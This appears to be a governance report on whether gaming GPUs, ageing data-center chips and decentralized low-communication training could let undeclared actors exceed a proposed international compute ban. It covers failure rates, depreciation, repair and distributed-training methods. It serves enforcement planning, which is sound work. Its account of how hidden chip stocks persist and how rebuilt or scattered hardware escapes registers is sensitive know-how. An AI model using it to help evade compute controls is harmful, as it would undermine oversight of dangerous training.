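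Gaming cards also use more electricity for the same work. The 96 RTX 4090s that match 16 H100s draw up to 43 kilowatts, against 11 kilowatts for the H100s. If the average RTX chip draws 200 watts, running all 111 million would take 22 gigawatts, while the 5.1 million H100s that nominally match them would need 3.6. A single card is easy to power and cool at home, but hundreds in one building require industrial wiring. Most gaming coolers also release heat inside the case, which works poorly when cards are packed side by side.

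A large cloud company can assign 10,000 accelerators to one training run in an afternoon, but 10,000 gaming GPUs may belong to nearly as many people, who run them for only part of the day. Gathering that many in one place would require buying them, and large orders leave invoices and delivery records.

Gaming GPUs are also spread across far more countries than AI accelerators. Carless estimates from data traffic that Steam has about 48 million monthly users in China and 39.5 million in the United States, but warns that differences in connection speed distort the split. Together, the two countries have 44% of Steam's monthly users. An agreement between their governments would leave out more than half of the world's gaming GPUs but less than a fifth of its AI accelerators. If Chinese players own the same mix of chips as everyone else, their GPUs nominally amount to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents,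 roughly the same as the accelerators Chinese companies have acquired lawfully.

Even after these discounts, the stock of gaming GPUs matters under a strict limit. If 99.9% of its nominal capacity were unusable, the remaining 5,100 H100-equivalents would still be 160 times the 32 H100s that could break the MIRI draft's ban in a year. Gaming GPUs would stop mattering only if the unusable share were far closer to 100%, or if the usable cards were too spread out to work together. Several proposed rules nonetheless exempt gaming cards.

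### Laptops, consoles and Apple computers

The central estimate includes about 24 million gaming laptops. Their GPUs average 27 trillion FLOP/s, a little over half the speed of the desktop cards, and thin cases make it hard to run the GPUs at full speed for weeks.

Game consoles contain similar graphics hardware. Sony had 125 million monthly users on its PlayStation Network in March 2026, according to Carless, although that includes owners of the older PlayStation 4 and some PC players. A PlayStation 5 can do about 20 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, so even if all of those users owned a PlayStation 5, the consoles would have the computing power of roughly 2.5 million H100s. But console makers allow only software they have approved, which makes consoles much harder to use for training than PCs. The earlier PlayStation 3 could run the Linux operating system until Sony removed the option in 2010, and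 the US Air Force built a supercomputer out of about 1,700 of those consoles that year.

Apple's computers offer a lot of memory but little computing power. The graphics processor shares the computer's main memory, which reaches 512 gigabytes in the largest version of the 2025 Mac Studio, enough to run some very large models. But the basic M4 chip does only about 4 trillion FLOP/s, so it takes more than 200 of them to match one H100. A hundred million Macs at that speed would match about 400,000 H100s.

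### What happened when people pooled their hardware

Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, shows how much consumer hardware people have put to a common use. It had about 30,000 active devices before the COVID-19 pandemic, and more than a million joined after it turned to the virus in early 2020. The project's scientists conservatively estimated its peak that spring at 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s, from about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. A higher figure that circulated at the time, 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, comes from converting the GPUs' work into the number of operations an ordinary processor would need for it.

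For AI, this peak equals only about 1,000 H100s, measured by their 16-bit speed. Much of the work ran at 32-bit precision, at which an H100 reaches 67 trillion FLOP/s without its matrix circuits, so the peak equals about 15,000 H100s running that sort of simulation.

The number of participants is a better guide than the speed, because cards have improved so much since then. The 280,000 GPUs would be 0.25% of the RTX chips in the central estimate. If the same share of today's owners joined a project, they would contribute about 13,000 H100-equivalents. That level of participation took a global emergency and a cause with almost no opponents, and activity fell steeply once the emergency had passed. The work also suited scattered computers, because each machine received its own piece of a simulation, worked on it for hours and sent back the result without exchanging anything with the others.

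Ethereum mining was much bigger because, until September 15, 2022, it paid people to run a calculation called hashing, which worked well on gaming GPUs. The network's total hash rate gives an idea of how many GPUs were mining. Shortly before mining ended, it was roughly 900 trillion hashes per second. Specialized mining machines plausibly did 15% of this, which leaves about 765 trillion for GPUs.

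| Assumed average card | Hashes per second | Cards |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as an RTX 3080 | 95 million | 8 million |
| A mix of newer and older cards | 50 million | 15 million |
| As fast as an AMD RX 580 | 30 million | 26 million |

The middle figure, 15 million cards, is more than 50 times the number of GPUs at Folding@home's peak. Their value for training would have been modest. If all of them had been RTX 3060 Ti cards, which compute about 60 million hashes per second, they would have equaled some 420,000 H100s in theoretical computing power, but many were older AMD cards without matrix circuits. The large mining farms were also very different from training clusters, because mining involves almost no communication between cards and miners saved money by attaching them through the slowest connections available.

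When Ethereum stopped rewarding miners, some sold their cards second-hand. Others switched to smaller cryptocurrencies such as Ethereum Classic, whose mining rewards could cover the costs of only a fraction of the cards. TechPowerUp reported that manufacturers shipped 12.7 million new desktop cards in the third quarter of 2021, at the height of the mining boom. They shipped about 12.5 million in the whole first half of 2023, based on the growth rate TechPowerUp gives for the following year. A slump in PC sales explains part of the fall, and cheap used cards probably contributed too. A few mining companies moved into AI, including CoreWeave, which started as an Ethereum miner but built its AI business on data-center chips.

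Before September 2022, millions of GPUs ran in mining farms that were conspicuous because of their large electricity bills. Within months, the cards were sold to new owners through online marketplaces, and there is no record of where they went. Inspectors would have found them far easier to account for before the sales.

### Gaming cards turned into AI hardware in China

In China, companies that could not get enough accelerators turned to gaming cards, and the US government responded by restricting the fastest ones. Under its export rules of October 2023, a chip's score is its speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Gaming chips that score 4,800 or more need permission for export to China. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, so Nvidia designed a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scores just under 4,800.

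The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, scores about 6,700, and Nvidia again made a Chinese version with reduced AI speed. After Washington began to restrict memory speed as well, Nvidia replaced that version in August with one that has less memory (24 gigabytes instead of 32) and lower memory speed. These limits cover only the top of the range. Chinese shops can freely sell the RTX 5070, which scores about 2,000.

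In late 2023, press reports described Chinese workshops that took RTX 4090s apart and rebuilt them for servers, with slimmer boards and coolers. Sellers later offered rebuilt RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. The extra memory halves the number of cards needed to hold a model, from 67 to 34 in the example with 100 billion parameters, and so reduces how much data has to pass between cards. It doesn't make the chip faster or improve its links to other cards. A register that recorded only the product name would understate the memory of these cards.

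No one has published a good estimate of how many cards the workshops have rebuilt. Valve's survey suggests that Steam users worldwide had about 1.5 million RTX 4090s in January 2026, but that figure would exclude converted cards, because a card in a server doesn't run Steam. Epoch AI's accelerator counts also omit them. Only the high estimate, which starts from Nvidia's totals and sales, would include them.

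## How long the chips keep working

The counts of AI accelerators so far include every chip sold, whether or not it still works. If these chips wore out within a few years, governments that stopped the sale of new ones could wait for the old stock to disappear. If they last for decades, inspectors will have to find them.

A chip's working life ends when the chip or its board breaks, when the maker stops supporting it with new software, or when the owner replaces it with a newer chip that does more work for the same electricity. Most owners who have retired data-center chips seem to have done so because newer ones were cheaper to run. An agreement that kept owners from getting better chips would remove that reason, so today's replacement cycle is a poor guide to how fast the stock would shrink.

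### What breaks

In an accelerator, stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor in the same package. The board underneath carries power regulators, connectors and many small resistors and capacitors.

Memory faults are among the most common faults in these chips. Error-correcting circuits can repair a single wrong bit, but two wrong bits in the same piece of data usually crash the program. Nvidia's A100 and H100 have spare rows of memory for such cases and swap one in at the next reset, so the fault becomes a lasting problem only when the spares run out. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) found that this and similar mechanisms dealt with 92% of uncorrectable memory errors on H100s.

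Heat also damages the parts around the chip. Materials expand by different amounts as they warm up, so repeated heating and cooling can crack solder or loosen a connector until the server no longer detects the GPU. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, lists loose connections and thermal cycling as frequent causes of this fault. Power regulators carry large currents and run hot, and capacitors age faster at high temperatures. Fans wear out mechanically, which matters more for gaming GPUs and air-cooled servers than for liquid-cooled racks, but they are the easiest part to replace.

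A heavy load shortens a chip's life mainly by heating the chip. A steady load at a moderate temperature can cause less wear than frequent switching between idle and full speed, because every switch strains the solder.

### Interrupted training runs

The most quoted failure figures come from Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, which lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these, and faults in their high-bandwidth memory caused 72 (Zeoli 2026, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*). Epoch AI includes smaller categories and counts 268 as GPU-related. The other 151 had causes such as software bugs and network faults.

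Meta counted 419 job interruptions in 54 days, 220 of them from faulty GPUs and memory. Over a full year, that would come to 17 interruptions for every 100 chips, 9 of them from those faults. These are stopped jobs, not discarded chips, so they don't support the common claim that 9% of H100s permanently fail each year. Zeoli notes that a restart and a spare memory row fix most memory errors.

Other companies' data confirm that many interruptions leave the hardware usable. According to *Leto* (2026), engineers at ByteDance resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large training jobs by restarting on the same hardware. The same paper cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training software was enough in 73% of cases. These results are too far apart to give a reliable ratio of dead chips to interruptions. Counting the servers that operators take out of use isn't reliable either, because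 operators also remove servers that are merely slow or suspect, as *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) explains in its account of a 504-GPU cluster.

Meta has since published data from a larger job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server held eight GPUs, the rate in the Llama 3 run was 3.8, so it has fallen by about 40%. High-bandwidth memory caused the most interruptions, 155 of 678. Faulty GPU computation, the top cause in the Llama 3 run, caused 50, and cooling systems caused 2. Together, GPU and memory faults occurred at a rate of about 3% per chip per year, a third of the Llama 3 rate. Part of the improvement came from quickly removing malfunctioning GPUs, and Salpekar and colleagues don't report how many returned to service.

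A few bad machines can also cause many interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to just seven servers.

Interruptions are a much bigger problem for large training runs than for small ones. A cluster of 32 H100s is enough to break the MIRI draft's ban in a year, and at Llama 3's interruption rate it would stop five or six times in that year.

### Chips that operators replaced

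Replacement counts are a better measure of lasting damage, but few operators publish them. Cui and colleagues studied 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days in Delta, a computer at the University of Illinois. According to Zeoli, the operators replaced six of these chips in those periods, an annual rate of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s.

These rates are very uncertain because six is a small number. The H100 rate rests on two replacements, which would fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3% a year. The conditions were also mild. Delta's chips are liquid-cooled, averaged about 40°C, and were busy only about half the time. Some AI companies run their chips much harder.

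The H100s had uncorrectable memory errors more often than the A100s. Cui and colleagues list 34 on the A100s, or one per chip every 32 years, and 24 on the H100s, or one per chip every 10 years. They suspect the difference is due to the H100's larger memory. In the earlier version of the study, a single GPU produced 99% of the nearly 39,000 errors in one category, so error counts can greatly exaggerate the number of bad chips.

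The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran with 18,688 Nvidia K20X cards from 2012 to 2019, provides a much longer record. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,319 cards installed before 2016, including replacements. Of these, 3,093 had an uncorrectable memory error and 1,127 lost their connection to the server. The other 15,099 had neither fault before they left service or the machine shut down. Roughly half of the original cards ran for about four years and the rest for more than six, so the average failure rate was between 4% and 5% a year. That rate may understate the risk, because the laboratory replaced thousands of cards it expected to fail soon.

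The average also doesn't show how sharply failures rose over time. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that in the early years Titan had about one GPU failure a week, or 0.3% of its cards per year. Failures began to climb in mid-2015. At the worst point, Titan was losing 12 cards a day, a rate of 23% a year.

Investigators traced the rise to a manufacturing fault on the card, outside the GPU chip. Min and colleagues describe it as failing resistors. Heat made the fault worse, and cards at the top of a rack, where the air was warmest, failed sooner. Nvidia no longer made the K20X, so the laboratory could not replace every card. By July 2017 it had found or commissioned 9,500 replacements.

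A card's position made a large difference to how long it lasted. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads the published survival curves as showing that over 95% of the cards in the coolest third of each cabinet lasted three years. After six years, survival within that third ranged from over 90% in the best positions to just over 60% in the worst. *SSH-Net* (2026), a newer analysis of the same cards, also finds that survival varied with a cabinet's location in the room, which it uses as a stand-in for temperature.

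Zeoli reports that only 0.4% of the 27,756 V100s in Summit, Titan's successor, ever had an uncorrectable two-bit memory error, although they were busy more than 80% of the time for five and a half years. The figure for Titan's older cards was 16%.

| Chips | Period | Events counted | Events per 100 chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s (Llama 3) | 54 days | All interruptions | 17 |
| 16,384 H100s (Llama 3) | 54 days | Faulty GPUs and high-bandwidth memory | 9 |
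| About 32,000 GPUs (Meta, 2026) | Not stated | Faulty GPU computation and high-bandwidth memory | 3 |
| 19,319 K20X cards (Titan) | Up to about 6.5 years | Memory errors and lost connections | 4 to 5 |
| 448 A100s (Delta) | 895 days | Chips replaced | 0.4 |
| 608 H100s (Delta) | 146 days | Chips replaced | 0.8 |

For gaming GPUs the evidence is mostly anecdotal, although Goedecke notes that former mining cards seem to keep working.

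### When software support ends

Nvidia chips run AI software using a driver and a set of programming tools called CUDA. CUDA 13.0, released in August 2025, dropped support for the generation of chips that includes the V100, about eight years after that generation came out. Developers can no longer use the latest CUDA tools to build programs for these chips, and newer AI software increasingly relies on features the chips lack.

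Chips that new versions of CUDA no longer support can still run everything written for earlier versions. An owner who keeps working copies of the older software can continue training models, but will miss security fixes and have to adapt new methods by hand. Losing support makes a chip less convenient and less valuable but does not reduce its training capacity. A control that depends on future software updates may therefore never reach the oldest chips.

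Several old chip models were about the same age when cloud companies stopped offering them to customers. Zeoli lists the V100, retired by Microsoft in September 2025 after eight years, and the P100, retired by Google in September 2026 after nine. The chips still worked in both cases.

### Why owners replace working chips

Power is scarce at many data centers, so an old chip takes up electricity that a better one could use. Goedecke cites a comparison in which Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. An owner who replaced A100s with B100s would get 2.5 times as much computing from the same power. Oak Ridge shut down Titan for a similar reason, since the lab's money and staff could achieve more with Summit.

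If no better chips were available, an owner would have reason to keep an old chip running as long as it earned more than it cost to run. The A100 easily does. According to Zeoli, it rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, down from $4.10 in 2020, and costs about $0.40 an hour to run, of which only $0.05 is electricity. Even if electricity cost ten times as much, the A100 would cover its running costs.

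A halt to new production would probably raise the price of renting chips. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, when capacity was short even though factories were shipping more chips than ever. A ban on large training runs would reduce demand, but companies could still use old chips to run existing models.

Companies still use their older chips heavily. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, though Goedecke, who cites both statements, notes that Amazon may have had spare A100s to use as replacements. CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 to rent out A100s until 2029, nine years after the model's launch. All three companies have an interest in long-lived chips, and their statements don't include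 how many chips failed. But these examples show that large numbers of old chips can stay profitable while newer ones are on sale.

### The dispute over accounting lives

Investors have also been arguing about chip lifetimes, but their concern is reported profits. A company that buys a machine spreads its cost over the machine's expected life, which is called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if the company assumes it will last four years. If the company assumes eight years, the annual expense halves and profits rise, even though the chip is the same.

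In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large technology companies of stretching the assumed lives of their servers. Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had all extended the assumed lives, in some cases to about six years, while Nvidia moved to releasing new chips every year. An earlier article in Fortune (2025) quotes a critic who puts the true economic life at one or two years.

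Nvidia replied that its customers assume a life of four to six years because that matches how long they have seen chips last and stay in use. The companies do not agree on a figure. According to the National Law Review, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers in 2025, while Meta lengthened its estimate.

The claim that GPUs physically last three years at most is poorly supported. Goedecke traced it to a 2024 social media post quoting an unnamed Google architect. The quote apparently came from a service that pays insiders for interviews. The architect gave a personal estimate and no failure data.

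By late 2026 the argument had moved away from how long chips physically last. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, objects to how American accounting rules treat the parts of a data center and changes in estimates, but does not find the assumed lives unreasonable. Zeoli accepts six years but argues that companies should charge more of the cost in the early years, when a chip earns most of its money. Rajgopal is more skeptical, arguing that the fact that old chips still work does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment is profitable.

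An A100 will still train a model as fast as it did in 2020, even if the company that owns it has written its value down to zero or wishes it had bought something else. If Burry is right, enforcement could become harder, because large companies would have reason to sell their chips sooner, to buyers inspectors know less about.

### How many chips would be left

If a fixed fraction of the surviving chips fails each year, the number still working after t years is

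N(t) = N0 · e^(−λt)

N0 is the starting number of chips and λ is the annual loss rate. The rate applies continuously, so a λ of 17% means that 15.6% of the chips are lost in the first year. The average chip lasts 1/λ years, or 20 years if λ is 5%.

The table starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents that buyers had acquired by the end of 2025. It treats them all as new, which is close to true because two thirds of that computing speed was less than a year old. It also assumes that nobody adds chips or repairs broken ones. The 17% rate assumes that every interruption in the Llama 3 run destroyed a chip, and the 9% rate assumes that only the GPU and memory faults did. The 5% rate is close to Titan's average, and the 0.4% rate is based on all chips replaced at Delta.

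| Assumption | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.4% a year | 19.6 million | 19.2 million | 18.5 million |
| Constant 5% a year | 15.6 million | 12.1 million | 7.4 million |
| Constant 9% a year | 12.8 million | 8.1 million | 3.3 million |
| Constant 17% a year | 8.5 million | 3.7 million | 0.7 million |
| Bell curve around 9 years | 19.9 million | 5.0 million | None |
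| Bell curve around 5 years | 10.0 million | 9,000 | None |

The last two rows use a different model, in which chips wear out at around the same age. Epoch AI used it in an earlier estimate of Nvidia's stock, with an average life of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and also tested averages of three and nine years. It chose five years as a midpoint between the lifetimes suggested by a study of Titan and by the Llama 3 run, but acknowledges that both count failures that may not have been permanent. The choice barely affected its results, because the stock was growing so fast that old chips were only a small share of it.

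Once growth stops, the number of chips left depends more on the choice of survival model than on the average lifetime. If 17% of the remaining chips are lost each year, the average chip lasts about six years, yet 700,000 H100-equivalents would remain after 20 years. If lifetimes instead follow the bell curve centered on nine years, the average chip lasts longer, but none would remain by then.

The bell curve centered on five years looks too pessimistic. It implies that about half of the A100s bought in early 2021 had failed by early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement or Summit's record. No one can yet rule out that most chips wear out at 10 or 15 years, because large AI accelerators have not existed that long. An agreement that relied on existing chips wearing out would therefore depend on failure rates that no one has been able to measure.

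Small hidden stocks would remain dangerous for longer than you would expect from the totals. An owner with 1,000 undeclared H100s would still have 32 working after about 20 years at an annual loss rate of 17%, 38 years at 9% and 69 years at 5%. Those 32 would be enough to break the ban in the MIRI draft.

### Why the loss rate would change

A constant failure rate means a ten-year-old chip is no more likely to fail in the next year than a new one. Real hardware often fails at a higher rate early in its life, when defects show up, and near the end, when parts wear out.

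New accelerator models are less reliable at first. *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions in training on newly introduced accelerators. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that when Meta added AMD's MI350X to its data centers, engineers cut the rate of training failures to less than half its peak by fixing problems that appeared only at scale. At Delta, most of the worst memory faults appeared during testing, before normal operation began. Failure rates from a cluster's first months, including those from the 54 days of the Llama 3 run, may therefore overstate the rates in later years.

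Titan shows the opposite risk. Its first two years suggested that the cards would last for centuries, but many failed at around three and a half years. A similar hidden defect in a popular H100 or Blackwell board could quickly disable much of today's stock, since most of it is about the same age, though other models might be unaffected.

Because some chips are more durable than others, more will still work after many years than the average failure rate implies. If half of the 20 million H100-equivalents failed at 5% a year and half at 17%, 4 million would remain after 20 years, almost all from the more durable half. If all of them failed at the average rate of 11%, only 2.2 million would remain.

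Repair would also slow the decline. Titan's operators replaced whole cards because the faulty part was hard to repair, but until Nvidia stopped making the K20X, cards were not scarce enough to justify the labor. The Chinese workshops that rebuild RTX 4090s for servers show that a GPU chip can keep working without its original board. If working accelerators became scarce, more owners would pay for such work. Because a broken chip might be repaired, inspectors could not simply remove it from the register when its owner reported it broken, which is one argument for certified destruction.

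Without new production, most spare parts would have to come from other machines. At an annual loss rate of 9%, about half of all eight-GPU servers would still have all eight GPUs working after a year. Owners could combine the surviving GPUs into fewer full servers, so that one failure wouldn't leave seven working GPUs unused. But boards, memory and network equipment would eventually run short, and owners of rare models would have fewer machines to take parts from. A cluster might therefore become unusable while its remaining chips still worked.

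Lighter use should help too, at least if it keeps the chips cooler. In the simplest case, failures depend only on the hours a chip runs, and t in the formula becomes operating time. At a loss rate of 9% for chips in constant use, a stock that ran a quarter of the time would keep 64% of its chips after 20 years instead of 17%. The owner would get less computation each year but could keep using the chips for much longer. Frequent heating and cooling would cancel some of the benefit.

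Chips in storage suffer almost no wear from heat or current, but moisture can still corrode contacts, and some capacitors deteriorate without power. None of the failure studies followed unpowered accelerators, so the loss rate in storage is unknown, though it is probably well below the rate in a busy data center. The 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents that buyers had acquired but not yet switched on at the end of 2025 had hardly aged.

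## What undeclared chips could train

Working chips threaten an agreement only if their owners can train something significant with them. The training-time formula gives a first estimate of what they could train. The estimates here again assume 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, at which one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

Two open projects are useful comparisons at the small end. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that paid participants trained over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At about six FLOP per parameter per token, this run used roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The open research project Marin started training a larger model, Marin 535B, in August 2026. Its planned total was 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026).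 At the large end, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest runs over the internet, which implies around 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Share of the stock at the end of 2025 | FLOP in one year | Comparable training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 in 1,250,000 | 5 × 10^23 | Covenant-72B |
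| 100 | 1 in 200,000 | 3 × 10^24 | Marin 535B; DeepSeek-R1 would take 15 months |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 3 × 10^26 | Three times the upper bound for most Claude models of 2026; half of Grok 4 |
| 1 million | 1 in 20 | 3 × 10^28 | 50 times Grok 4 |

The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft exempts would need more than a year to train a model that breaks its ban, while 100 would need about four months and 10,000 little more than a day. If the ban were set at 10^27 FLOP, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach it, and a million would need 12 days.

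The comparison with Claude is the most worrying for enforcement, because 10,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) notes that Anthropic's bound includes post-training and suggests that unmonitored chips may already be enough to train dangerous models. A commenter replies that the bound covers most of Anthropic's 2026 models but may not cover the strongest. Anyone with hidden chips would also have to match Anthropic's training methods, many of which are secret.

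### What the formula leaves out

The formula's speed is optimistic because it assumes half of an H100's 8-bit peak, which equals the chip's entire 16-bit peak. Marin's run uses 11 racks of 72 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 2,000 H100s. At the formula's rate, the run would take 16 days, but Marin planned for about three months. Covenant-72B was similarly slow. At full strength, its participants processed about 236 million tokens every 21 minutes on at least 160 Blackwell chips, a fifth of the formula's rate. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet, did better. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives a utilization of 36% to 41%, presumably of the 16-bit peak, which would be about 40% of the formula's rate.

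If undeclared chips also ran at a fifth of the formula's rate, breaking the MIRI draft's ban in a year would take 160 H100s instead of 32. Every total in the table would also fall to a fifth of its listed value.

Memory limits training mainly when there are few chips. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which determines the model size for a given number of FLOP. The next table applies this rule to a year of training, assuming 16 bytes of memory per parameter and 80 gigabytes per H100.

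| H100s | Parameters | Tokens | Memory needed | Memory available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.0 TB | 1.3 TB |
| 100 | 160 billion | 3.2 trillion | 2.6 TB | 8 TB |
| 10,000 | 1.6 trillion | 32 trillion | 26 TB | 800 TB |
| 1 million | 16 trillion | 320 trillion | 260 TB | 80,000 TB |

The 16 H100s would have little room left for intermediate results. Many recent models also need more memory than this rule suggests, because they are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Marin 535B, for example, uses 23 billion of its 535 billion. This design reduces the computation needed but not the memory. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so training it by the common method takes 10.7 terabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of 100 H100s. Developers can move some of the values to a server's ordinary memory, as Covenant-72B's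 participants did.

Data would be scarce only for the largest chip counts in the table. Covenant-72B's developers used mostly public web text, and Marin assembled 18 trillion tokens, several times what training on 100 H100s would require. Training on a million H100s would require almost 18 times as many tokens as Marin assembled.

Hardware failures also matter more in large runs. At the interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a run on 10,000 H100s would stop about five times a day, and a run on a million would stop about every three minutes. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates a run on 1.2 million chips with about six times that rate per chip. When every failure stopped the whole run, the chips spent 27% of their time on useful work. Letting the run continue on the remaining chips raised this to 58%, and dividing the chips into 16 groups that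 did not wait for each other raised it to 93%.

The time needed to move data would also limit training on a million chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this limits training beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, although processing more data between updates might raise the limit. The 3 × 10^28 FLOP in the table is therefore probably out of reach with current methods.

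A training run just above the MIRI draft's limit does not take many people. Marin had ten full-time staff when its run began, according to the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). The team first trained a series of smaller models to predict how the large one would behave, using about 1% of the planned computation. That figure excludes earlier projects, two of which each trained models with up to 10^23 FLOP, nearly 4% of the main run's computation. Marin publishes its code, data recipes and failed experiments, so another developer could skip much of this work. A developer looking for better methods than the published ones would need far more computation for experiments.

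### How low-communication training works

With standard methods, slow connections between machines can bring a training run almost to a halt. Each machine trains a copy of the model on different data. After every step, the machines average the adjustments computed from their data so that all the copies stay identical. Epoch AI calculates that for a model with 671 billion parameters, one such exchange would take eight days over home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

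Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a low-communication method in which each round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model, with parameters θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others. The main experiment used 500 steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters, θᵢ, from the ones it started with. The difference is its update.
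4. The sites average their updates. With k sites, the average is Δ = (1/k) · Σ(θ − θᵢ).
5. A second optimization step applies this average to the shared model, along with some of the momentum from previous rounds. The next round starts from the result.

With 500 local steps, the sites communicate 500 times less often. Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight sites and a 150-million-parameter model. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means the model predicts text better), while standard training with the same data and computation reached 15.30. A standard run with eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

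Compression reduces the traffic further. In the Covenant-72B run, each site divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each, rounded to 2 bits. It added most of the rest to the next round's update, so small changes were delayed instead of lost. Each number sent also needed 12 bits to give its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The sites also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, so they sent over 4,000 times less data than if they had exchanged full updates after every step.

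### What the published runs achieved

To test the method on larger models, Google researchers trained models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters on the company's TPUs, dividing each run among up to eight copies of the model (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*). With eight copies, the prediction error was 3.9% higher than with standard training for the smallest model, but 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion parameters. At 10 billion parameters, two copies did slightly better than standard training and four did 0.3% worse.

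They also simulated the connection speeds that larger models would need. To keep the chips computing at least half the time, a 405-billion-parameter model would need links of 127 gigabits per second with standard training, or 0.7 gigabits per second with 300 local steps between exchanges. Even the lower speed is more than ten times a typical home upload speed. These figures assume no compression.

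INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, was an early test of training over real internet connections. Servers in five countries trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then took one to seven minutes to exchange 8-bit updates. The chips spent 83% of their time computing when the servers were on several continents and 96% when they were all in the United States.

The resulting model was weak. Lidin and colleagues tested it on MMLU, an exam with four answers per question, and it got 33% right. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model trained on twice as many tokens, got 42%. They also tested a partly trained version of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that the company Nous Research was training over the internet. It got 24%, no better than guessing.

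Covenant-72B got 67%, slightly more than LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data center in 2023 with almost twice as much data. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests, including one of everyday reasoning. Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and took 70 seconds to exchange updates, at download speeds of 500 megabits per second and upload speeds of 110. So by March 2026, a group of strangers could produce a model about as good as an open model from 2023.

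However, each participant had to provide at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are equivalent to about 20 H100s and already count as a covered cluster under the MIRI draft. INTELLECT-1 used servers with eight H100s each.

Only one of these runs relied mainly on gaming GPUs. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, July 2026) describes the training of Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. Most gaming cards have too little memory to train such a model alone, so the developers divided it into seven consecutive parts and gave each machine one part. Machines compressed the data passing between parts about a hundredfold before sending it over the internet, and those with the same part occasionally averaged a fraction of their parameters. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run. The system processed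 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a central cluster of H100s, and the model was nearly as good as one trained centrally.

| Run | Parameters | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, largest model (2025) | 10 billion | 1 × 10^22 | Google TPUs |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 | On average 17 contributors with at least eight B200s each |
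| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with gaming GPUs, not all at once |

Pluralis-8B shows that limited memory and slow connections do not rule out training on gaming GPUs. But the run's overall speed, 170,000 tokens per second, matches only nine H100s at the formula's rate. At that speed, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take more than three and a half years. To break the MIRI draft's ban within a year, a project would need nearly four times as much computing power and would have to keep its contributors for the whole year.

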